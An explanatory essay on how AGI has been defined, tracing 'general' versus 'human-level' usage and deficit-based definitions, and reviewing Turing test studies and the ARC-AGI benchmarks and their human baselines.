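# Defining AGI: the absence of clear deficits relative to humans, or human-level intelligence

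## How "general" and "human-level" came to name the same goal

Most writers agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities, unlike AI that handles a single task or field. They disagree about how broad and how strong those abilities must be, and whether either should be measured against people. On one common view, AGI has arrived once nobody can point to an ability that people have and the AI plainly lacks. Critics reply that this describes human-level AI and should be called that, because "general" suggests a kind of intelligence one could define without mentioning people. The two terms have been near-synonyms for most of their history, largely because the people who used them were reacting against the same thing.

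### Narrow AI and a name for its opposite

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else unless programmers substantially rebuilt it. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues (2011) added a second IBM machine, Watson, which defeated two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in early 2011 but got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any frequent flier could have answered. Moving Watson to healthcare or a call centre would have taken so much reprogramming that they compared it to brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

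The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. *AGI*, a 2025 briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, dates the paper to November 1997. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, feared that fully automated arms production would destabilise relations between rival powers, and he needed a term for the AI that would automate it. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

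The definition therefore referred to people from the start, both as a standard for the machine's power and as the workers it would replace. But Gubrud allowed the machine any design and did not require it to be conscious. He also doubted that AI would stay at the human level for long. A computer that reasoned as well as a person would probably exceed human intelligence, because it would also have fast arithmetic and huge databases and would never tire. He expected AI to develop through odd forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

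Gubrud's coinage did not catch on. Ben Goertzel's 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?* describes a second coinage about five years later, from which the term spread. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

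Goertzel rejected the term "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using for roughly the same idea. He objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for systems like Deep Blue, which was a very strong chess player, and that the philosopher John Searle had given "strong AI" a different meaning, the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" avoided both problems and recalled the "g factor" of psychology, a statistical measure reflecting that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Because the g factor comes from testing people, "general" had a human association from the start, even though the word seems free of any human standard. Goertzel also had a reservation about "general", because no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem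 than at others.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) appeared in 2007, although Goertzel's post gives 2005. Its preface presented the term as a name for a body of work that had not had one. In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel described how a community formed, with a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, a full conference in Memphis in 2008, and one every year after that. At the workshop he realised how many researchers had been pursuing AGI quietly because they feared that talking about it openly would harm their reputations.

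In a 2024 Scientific American article, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" used to separate colleagues doing meaningful work from those seen as wasting their time. She adds that some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the term was first used to mark a contrast with narrow AI, and a rough meaning was enough for that.

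### The older phrase

John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name, already called the original goal that Mitchell mentions "human-level AI". In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) recalled that "all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal", and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims came along only in the 1970s. This is a participant's memory decades after the fact, but other evidence supports it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had been writing AI programs since the 1950s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that any system able to manipulate symbols in certain ways has what it needs for "general intelligent action". They defined this as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action", so "general" already meant as broad as a human being two decades before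 Gubrud.

McCarthy's complaint about his field was also close to Goertzel's. In his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy objected that slow progress had led people to redefine AI in ways that left humans some of the work a human-level program should do. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) called human-level AI the eventual goal of all AI research and judged most work at the time too limited to reach it. Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, also used the phrase "human-level AI" and tied it to the jobs people do for pay.

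Goertzel explained why the younger group wanted a new name when Luke Muehlhauser asked him about continuity with the older discussions. He said those discussions tended to tie the goal to one method, such as McCarthy's use of formal logic. He wanted a community open to every approach and, by Muehlhauser's account, said it was important not to found the effort on the older discussions. This was a disagreement about method, and the goal stayed the same. The opening chapter of the 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, even makes McCarthy's historical claim using the new term, calling AGI "the original focus of the AI field".

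The terms then merged, sometimes within a single sentence. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, announced a roadmap to "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)", making "human-level" part of what the abbreviation meant. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, did much the same in MIRI's 2013 post *What is AGI?*. When he introduced Nilsson's "human-level AI", he remarked in passing that this was what he had been calling AGI.

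The same post shows how "general" came to mean "human-level". Muehlhauser first defined general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means achieving goals in many different fields without wasting resources and makes no reference to people. But all four tests he then considered used a human standard, probably because people were the only working example of broad intelligence to compare a machine with. The tests were whether a program could pass for human in a half-hour conversation, whether a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar American home, whether a robot could earn a degree at a human university, and whether a machine could do the jobs that people do.

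Some writers kept the ideas apart. In their introduction to a 2012 collection of papers on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel described AGI as research that treats intelligence as "a general-purpose capability" that can extend to fundamentally new areas, and they made no comparison with humans. *Artificial general intelligence*, a page on the LessWrong Wiki, warned that comparing an AI's performance with a person's is often anthropomorphism. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, however, calls "human-level" the more candid phrase because it is openly centred on people. In ordinary usage, people have mostly ignored the distinction. The common definition today, as METR gives it, is a hypothetical system that does at least as well as humans on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks".

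### Three readings of the goal

Three different standards have been sharing these two names.

- No clear deficit relative to humans. A deficit is a task or ability at which an AI does clearly worse than the humans it is compared with. On a deficit-based definition, AGI exists once no such task or ability can be found.
- Performance at a stated human level. Someone names a range of tasks and a group of people, and the AI qualifies by doing as well as those people on those tasks. This is human-level AI in the strict sense.
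- Breadth defined without humans. An AI qualifies by succeeding across a wide enough range of problems, whatever people would score on them. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later worked out a mathematical measure of this kind.

The absence of clear deficits and human-level intelligence both use people as the standard, and they are easy to confuse. A search for deficits has no fixed list of tasks, so a single newly discovered gap can overturn the judgment that an AI is AGI. A stated human level does have a list, and an AI can meet it while doing badly at everything else. The tasks on that list have changed over the years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and "grease a car." Mitchell told Scientific American that once it was obvious robots would keep struggling with physical objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive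 tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

How far the readings diverge in practice depends on a system's capability profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across many abilities. People's abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a test of one is a rough guide to others. Ernest Davis, in OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, points out that human tests rely on the test taker having the basic features of human intelligence, which an AI may lack. Chess is the classic example. Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. For a person, the inference has some basis, since grandmasters can generally also hold a conversation and find their way around. Machines later surpassed the best players, but MIRI noted in 2013 that AGI still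 seemed decades away.

The following table uses invented numbers to compare the three readings across different ability profiles. Each score is the percentage of test problems solved, and the bottom row gives a typical adult's scores as the human baseline. Suppose that a clear deficit means scoring more than ten points below the adult on any ability, that "human level" means equalling or beating the adult on at least three of the four abilities, and that "broad" means solving at least 40 percent of the problems for every ability, whatever the adult scores.

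| | Mathematics | Conversation | Learning a new game | Estimating odds | No clear deficit? | Human level? | Broad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 95 | 92 | 35 | 90 | no | yes | no |
| System Y | 52 | 90 | 81 | 22 | yes | yes | no |
| System Z | 60 | 65 | 60 | 60 | no | no | yes |
| Typical adult | 50 | 90 | 80 | 20 | | | |

System X scores far above the adult in some columns and far below in another. It reaches the stated human level but has an obvious deficit in learning new games. System Y does about as well as a person at everything, including the things people do badly, so it has no clear deficit relative to the adult. But it is very bad at estimating odds, so it fails a test of breadth that doesn't depend on human scores, as the typical adult would. System Z excels at nothing and converses far worse than a person, but it is the only one of the three that counts as broad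 under that test.

The thresholds, like the scores, are invented. If the threshold for breadth were 30 percent instead of 40, System X would also pass. Anyone who uses one of these definitions has to choose thresholds, even if they never write them down.

For decades, researchers could say "AGI" or "human-level AI" without having to choose between them, because a program that scores superbly in one area and close to zero in the others fails all three tests at any sensible threshold. McCarthy observed in 2005 that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the web. Adams and colleagues judged in 2011 that every AI system lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. Muehlhauser leaned towards Nilsson's standard but openly deferred the choice, writing in MIRI's post that he expected to pick a new working definition sometime in the next 20 years, as AGI drew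 nearer.

Thirteen years later, the strongest AI systems look much like System X. They outperform nearly everyone at some abilities and trail ordinary people at others, so the same machine can qualify as AGI on one reading and not on another, and some people have already declared that AGI is here. The wording also has practical consequences now that governments have begun to mention AGI in strategies and policies and companies have written it into contracts. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and one of the founders of the AGI community, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all definitions of AGI. According to press reports recounted in *agi (disambiguation)*, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI had developed systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits, a standard that fits none of the three readings.

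## How a definition by the absence of deficits works

In December 2024, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that people will know AGI is here once it is "simply impossible" to come up with "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". OpenAI's o3 model had just scored far higher on his puzzles than earlier language models, but Chollet thought it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks.

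Strictly speaking, this is a way to recognise AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, defines AGI separately in its *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. But the absence of deficits can also serve as a definition, and the foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, uses it that way. In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he said that once AI can do anything a human can, "it's basically AGI".

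### The strict form and the weaker form

Let T be a set of tasks. For each task t in T, let H(t) be the score of the people chosen for the comparison and A(t) the AI's score. The strict form of the definition is then:

A(t) ≥ H(t) for every task t in T.

A deficit is any task for which A(t) is lower than H(t), and brilliance at other tasks cannot make up for it.

Taken literally, this definition would disqualify an exact copy of a person. Scores vary by chance, so if a typical adult and an exact copy of that adult each did a thousand tasks, the copy would score slightly lower on about half of them, ignoring ties. The obvious fix is to allow a margin, d, so that the AI only has to reach H(t) − d.

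The word "every" causes more trouble, because nobody can try every task. People who say that an AI has no *obvious* deficits therefore mean something weaker:

No competent searcher, making a reasonable effort, finds a task t in T for which H(t) − A(t) is greater than d.

The strict form describes what the AI can do, while the weaker form describes the result of a search for deficits. The verdict on the same AI can therefore change with who searches, for how long, and how large a gap counts as a deficit. Someone who chats with it for five minutes will miss gaps that an experimental psychologist could find in an afternoon.

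Someone who says that an AI has no obvious deficits could mean that none are easy to find, or that none are plain once found. The third series of ARC-AGI tests, which consists of 135 puzzle games, illustrates the difference. Anyone who watches a person finish a game that an AI cannot play will see the gap at once, but finding it took a lot of work. Kamradt told Push to Talk that the foundation had to hire eleven game developers to make the games. Each game started as a half-page description that the whole team could criticise. The developers then built it, tried it on colleagues and finally gave it to people who had never seen it, and they reworked any game that those people couldn't beat.

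Chollet's T contains only tasks that ordinary people find easy, so an AI could trail surgeons and concert violinists by a wide margin and still qualify. The tasks must also be hard for the AI, so the gap has to be large. He gave the example of the next version of the puzzles, on which he thought o3 might score under 30 percent and a smart person over 95. But the definition is strict in requiring that finding such a task be "simply impossible", with no limit on the number of searchers or their time. If a thousand specialists needed ten years to find one task that children can do and the AI cannot, the AI would not be AGI by this standard.

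### Why one gap is enough

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the third ARC-AGI series, told Push to Talk that people can safely rule out AGI while AI still fails the benchmark, but that solving it would not mean AGI had arrived. This is because a claim about every task in T is false if it fails for one of them, but success on some tasks doesn't show that it holds for the rest.

Kamradt describes the same idea as a falsifiable claim that "we don't have AGI" because people can solve these problems and AI cannot. This gets the logic slightly wrong, because the claim that one task can refute is "we have AGI". On a deficit-based definition, "we don't have AGI" means that a deficit exists somewhere, and producing one establishes it. If AI later masters the games, Kamradt's evidence is gone, but the conclusion could still be true because of some other deficit.

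A failed search for deficits is still some evidence that they are rare. If someone drew 300 tasks at random from T and found no deficit, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the AI has deficits in less than about 1 percent of T, using a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of tasks drawn). But if T contains a million tasks, the AI could still have nearly ten thousand deficits.

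Drawing tasks at random also requires a list to draw from, and critics of human-level definitions argue that no such list is possible because people keep learning new skills and inventing new games and jobs. People can also think about how they learn, which is another skill. Some of these critics conclude that "human-level" has no definite meaning, and that one should start from tasks somebody has already specified, such as the work of a particular occupation.

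An open search avoids much of this problem. A birdwatcher who can recognise a swan can refute the claim that all swans are white by finding one black swan, without a register of every swan in the world. Similarly, a searcher can show a deficit with one task that the system fails and some evidence that people can do it, which is usually easy to get by asking a few people to try.

The reply only works for refutation, though. Without a list, nobody can say how much of T a search has covered, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is when the search finds nothing. Searchers also still need a rough boundary to decide whether smelling sour milk or carrying a sofa downstairs belongs in T, but drawing a boundary is much easier than listing everything inside it.

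### Turing's imitation game

The oldest search of this kind is the imitation game, or Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden respondents, a person and a machine, and has to say which one is the person. The interrogator may ask about anything, so nobody has to list human abilities beforehand. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), by the psychologist Robert French, quotes Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questions. The prediction specifies a searcher, a time limit and a threshold, all of which the word "obvious" leaves open.

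Machines took much longer than that. In earlier three-way tests with older language models, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90 percent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first clear passes. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants, who took turns as interrogator and as human respondent. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the one they thought was human. The most successful machine was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, 56 percent of the time. When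 the researchers repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, the newer GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and LLaMa again won 56 percent.

Passing a test like this means that the interrogators failed to find a difference between the machine and a human, which could also happen if they weren't trying. As Jones and Bergen point out, any machine would win half its games if interrogators guessed at random. They therefore included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators correctly chose the human over ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so the method could detect a wide gap. Anyone who claims that an AI has no deficits should likewise be able to show that the same search finds deficits in a weaker system.

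Whether a system passes also depends on the threshold. When GPT-4.5 was told to convince the interrogator that it was human but given no character to play, interrogators identified the real person about 64 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen do not count this as a robust pass, because the undergraduates did significantly better than chance. But it fits Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70 percent of the time. The choice of searcher mattered too. This version of GPT-4.5 won 42 percent of its games against online participants and only 28 percent against undergraduates, who may have benefited from quizzing each other about campus life.

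Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a longer search in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. They preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the machine, GPT-5.2. There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few verdicts, the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time over a longer run, and the study had no weak machine like ELIZA as a check. The most useful finding is that the judges searched hard for a weakness the model no longer had. In 23 rounds a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only 2 of those judgments were correct.

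The following table compares the choices behind these searches with those in Chollet's statement.

| Search | Who searches | For how long | What counts as finding a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's prediction | An average interrogator | 5 minutes | Being right more than 70 percent of the time |
| Jones and Bergen | Undergraduates and online participants | 5 or 15 minutes | Being right significantly more than half the time |
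| Segersven and Henttonen | Finnish speakers from a university's participant database | No limit | Being right significantly more often than wrong |
| Chollet's statement | Anyone | No limit | A task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI |

### The seagull test

People still disagree about what passing the Turing test means. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who take passing as a sign of intelligence, people who accept that language models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. Failures matter more than passes for a deficit-based definition, and French (1990) raised the main difficulty with them.

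French imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but give up, because pebbles also move through the air, balloons also stay up, and penguins also have wings and feathers. Instead, they watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, run any experiment they like, and agree that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. This test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, because it only detects things that fly like a Nordic seagull. French concluded that the Turing test similarly detects human intelligence and is of little use for detecting intelligence in general.

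French's examples were questions that draw on unconscious associations. An interrogator could ask both respondents to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most people would find the first awful and the second rather sweet, because of half-noticed echoes of words like "ugly" and "snugly". The interrogator polls some people beforehand and picks as the human the respondent whose ratings are closer to theirs. French argued that banning such questions wouldn't help, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems or analogies depend on the same associations. Questions could also reveal differences between bodies. Someone with eyes on their knees would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways differently, and a good enough interrogator could detect this, although nobody thinks eye position has anything to do with intelligence.

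French's philosophers accept that "failing the Test proves nothing", while Donkers said the reverse about the ARC-AGI games. Both can be right, because they are talking about different kinds of failure. A machine that cannot do something general intelligence requires isn't generally intelligent, but one that merely does something in an unhuman way may still be. So anyone who uses a deficit-based definition has to distinguish deficits from other differences between machines and humans.

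One workable way to tell a deficit from a difference is to ask what makes an answer right. A machine that can't finish a level of a puzzle game does worse than a player who can, by a standard that doesn't depend on resembling people. But a rating of "Flugly" can only be correct by matching the one people give, so a machine that rates it 3 when most people say 8 is different from them but not worse.

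The rule is awkward to apply to questions about people's reactions, such as how most people would rate the name. That question has a right answer, which an advertising agency would pay for. A machine that couldn't predict people's reactions would have a real deficit, even though not sharing them is only a difference. Many jobs need this kind of knowledge, so human peculiarities cannot simply be left out of T.

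In recent Turing tests, interrogators mostly found differences between machines and humans rather than deficits in the machines. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a respondent was human, so a machine can be identified by being too capable, which is not a deficit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". This is true even of GPT-4.5, which interrogators judged to be human 73 percent of the time. They responded to it differently than to real people, so in one sense they detected a difference but misread it.

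French's prediction that machines would always fail has held up less well. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he still maintained that only a physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of a person could pass. He had considered programmers entering human associations by hand, which looks hopeless, but language models learn many of them from human writing. The new results make his claim look too strong, though they don't quite refute it, since few lay interrogators making small talk would have polling data on made-up words.

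### Failing a test and lacking an ability

A refutation by counterexample also works only if the AI failed because it lacks the ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a student who cheats can pass without knowing the material, and an anxious student who knows it can fail.

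The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI. A model's score can depend on the wording of the prompt, how the software splits text into pieces, or the required answer format. False-belief tests, for example, check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model not trained to follow instructions may fail to answer in the required form, yet assign a higher probability to the correct continuation of the story than to an incorrect one.

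Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in one direction only. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds really has the ability or has found a trick, but they tend to take failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, and suspect it comes from a reasonable wish not to read human qualities into machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has named a related mistake "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In tests of grammar, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this could mean expecting near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's errors as slips. In principle, a deficit-based definition can easily avoid this mistake by setting H(t) to what people actually score under matching conditions, instead of assuming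 it is 100 percent.

These are good reasons to check a supposed deficit before announcing it, but they could also become an excuse for never accepting one, since a better prompt might always have worked. A sensible compromise is to count a failure as a deficit if it persists through reasonable changes of wording and format, the kind one would allow a person who had misunderstood the instructions. How much hidden competence matters also depends on the purpose, since a scientist studying minds may care about it, while an employer has little use for an ability that nobody can get the system to show.

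GPT-4.5, for example, had a win rate of 36 percent without a character to play and 73 percent with one, so the lower rate did not reflect an inability to imitate people. In Bergen's reading, the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The lower rate therefore still pointed to a deficit, in working out what the task required.

### Moving goalposts

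Deficit-based definitions are open to the complaint that people raise the standard whenever AI reaches it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard recounts a friend saying in late 2025 that most people in 1995, if shown today's AI, would call its intelligence humanlike or better. Chess mattered less as a sign of thinking after Deep Blue's victory, and GPT-4.5 got little news coverage when it passed the Turing test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people protect humanity's special status by dismissing each skill as mechanical once a machine has it.

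Hofstadter may well be right about the psychology, but a deficit-based definition requires looking for new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. The standard has always been that no gap remains, and each test is one attempt to find one. Chollet was also making this defence six months before o3's result. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said that if a language model reached 80 percent on his puzzles, one would still have to look at how, because training on millions of similar puzzles would amount to memorisation. When o3's score arrived, he called it a genuine breakthrough and repeated that passing the test was not the same as being AGI.

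The complaint is fair in some cases. People move the goalposts if they say in advance that a certain task would be enough for AGI and withdraw this once a machine can do it, or if they add new tasks that most people fail. Béchard jokes that AI must now solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human". Falling short on these tasks would not be a deficit relative to ordinary people. A new test leaves the standard unchanged if ordinary people do clearly better on it than the AI, so this is a useful thing to check.

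The critics' stronger objection is that the search for deficits has no set end. A sceptic can always ask for another month of searching, and Chollet's wording sets no limit. A definition can prevent this by specifying in advance who will search, for how long, and how large a gap counts as a deficit, much as Turing specified an average interrogator. Anyone who uses such a definition has to accept that a more patient searcher might still find a deficit.

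## The ARC-AGI tests: measuring the remaining gap

Chollet's remark about easy tasks came out of a project that has tried since 2019 to measure how far AI falls short of people. He made the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles and later started the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop, which has released two more sets. By December 2026, AI had caught up with ordinary people on all three, but the foundation had not declared that AGI had been achieved.

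### How developers buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by training the machine on enormous amounts of data. His main example of the second method was OpenAI Five, an AI that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, people well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

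In the extreme case, a program could store every situation it has met in a game along with a good move, then copy the move from whichever stored situation is most similar to the current one. With unlimited data it would play any video game well, but it would have learned almost nothing useful elsewhere. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because they have to learn a game like chess using abilities that also work for other things.

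Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at unfamiliar tasks. For a single task, his formula comes down to roughly this:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much a solution that worked in training would have to change to work in the test. If two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, but one needed a quarter as much prior knowledge and experience, it counts as four times as intelligent on that task. A system's overall intelligence is its average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one.

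The formula measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. No general method can calculate that length, so nobody can apply the formula directly. The puzzles are a practical substitute. They try to control the quantities in the formula, rather than measure them, by using new tasks, giving only a few examples of each, and relying on knowledge everyone has.

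Chollet took that shared knowledge from core knowledge theory, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with a few basic assumptions about the world. They expect objects to hold together and persist, and some objects to pursue goals. They can also compare and add small numbers and grasp simple geometry, such as distance and the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn about them. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not settled the exact list and that his puzzles might not capture it properly.

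### Two generations of grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the solver has to realise that a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. Chollet made about 1,000 tasks but did little testing on people. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task. Two people later tried the private tasks reserved for competitions and scored 97 and 98 percent, according to the foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

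The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by having a computer try huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Language models did worse for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0 percent and GPT-4o 5 percent. In the December 2024 results, ARC Prize measured o3 at 75.7 percent with limited computing power and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much. The larger run cost roughly $4,560 per task at later prices, while a person would do a task for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

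ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but dropped tasks that a brute-force search could solve, and it combined several rules in one puzzle. In one task, small coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key. The solver must colour each larger shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. AI systems detected symmetries and connections between the shapes but failed to treat the rectangles as symbols. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that the released version of o3 scored 3.0 percent at its medium setting, and they regarded any score under 5 percent as mostly noise.

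People found these puzzles harder too. Kamradt said in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66 percent, while the launch announcement by ARC Prize (2025) put the human average at 60 percent. In the paper by Chollet and colleagues, 66 percent is the share of attempted test grids that people solved, apparently across the whole collection, which includes an easier training set. The announcement's 60 percent is for the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize also used to score o3, so it is the right number to compare with o3's 3 percent. The 407 participants attempted only about 33 test grids each, so neither number is an average of scores on a complete exam.

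The 57-point gap then narrowed. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for a system that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the foundation's grand prize with 91.25 percent on the private tasks, using a system that runs without an internet connection. The previous year's winner had scored 24 percent.

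Some of this progress may have come from training on ARC-like puzzles, a way of raising scores that Chollet described in 2019. ARC Prize gave models the grids as numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. But in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the ones that work. The model then practises on tasks much like the private ones without ever seeing them. ARC Prize could not say how much this had helped, or whether any company had done it on purpose.

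### Games without instructions

The third generation, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with games. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to find a way through a maze and work out how to deal with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned so far.

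The scoring is meant to measure learning efficiency directly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats every move as a unit of experience. For each level, it divides a human baseline by the number of moves the AI needs and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it scores 25 percent for that level, and if it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The AI loses no points for thinking longer between moves.

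ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results at launch in March as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The squaring in the scoring formula makes these scores lower than a simple count of finished levels would be, but the models must still have failed to finish most levels. ARC Prize stops an AI on any level where it has used five times the typical human number of moves, and an AI that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4 percent.

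### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with 458 participants and 135 games. Members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. They saw each game only once and had a single attempt at it, so the results show how people handle something new.

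A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two people on a panel of about ten finished all its levels, and most of the 414 candidates were left out. The claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games is therefore true by construction, and it does not imply that any one person could finish them all.

Across the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and finished 145 of them, or 42 percent. All 10 players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. The overall rate for the private games is probably lower, because ARC Prize made them harder.

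People did somewhat better than these numbers suggest. In bp35, eight of the players who didn't finish completed at least six of the nine levels. Many players also seem to have given up early. They had about 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, perhaps because switching to an easier game would earn them another $5 sooner. But in sp80, seven of the 12 players completed at most two of the six levels, so that game was hard from the start.

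A hard game can also qualify by luck. If only one person in ten could finish a game, a panel of ten would include at least two successful players about 26 percent of the time. The study is good evidence that the games require no special training, but some of them are too hard to count as "easy for regular humans", which Chollet's criterion requires. The comparison between humans and AI is also uneven, because the human score of 100 percent combines the best results of a panel, while each AI takes the test alone.

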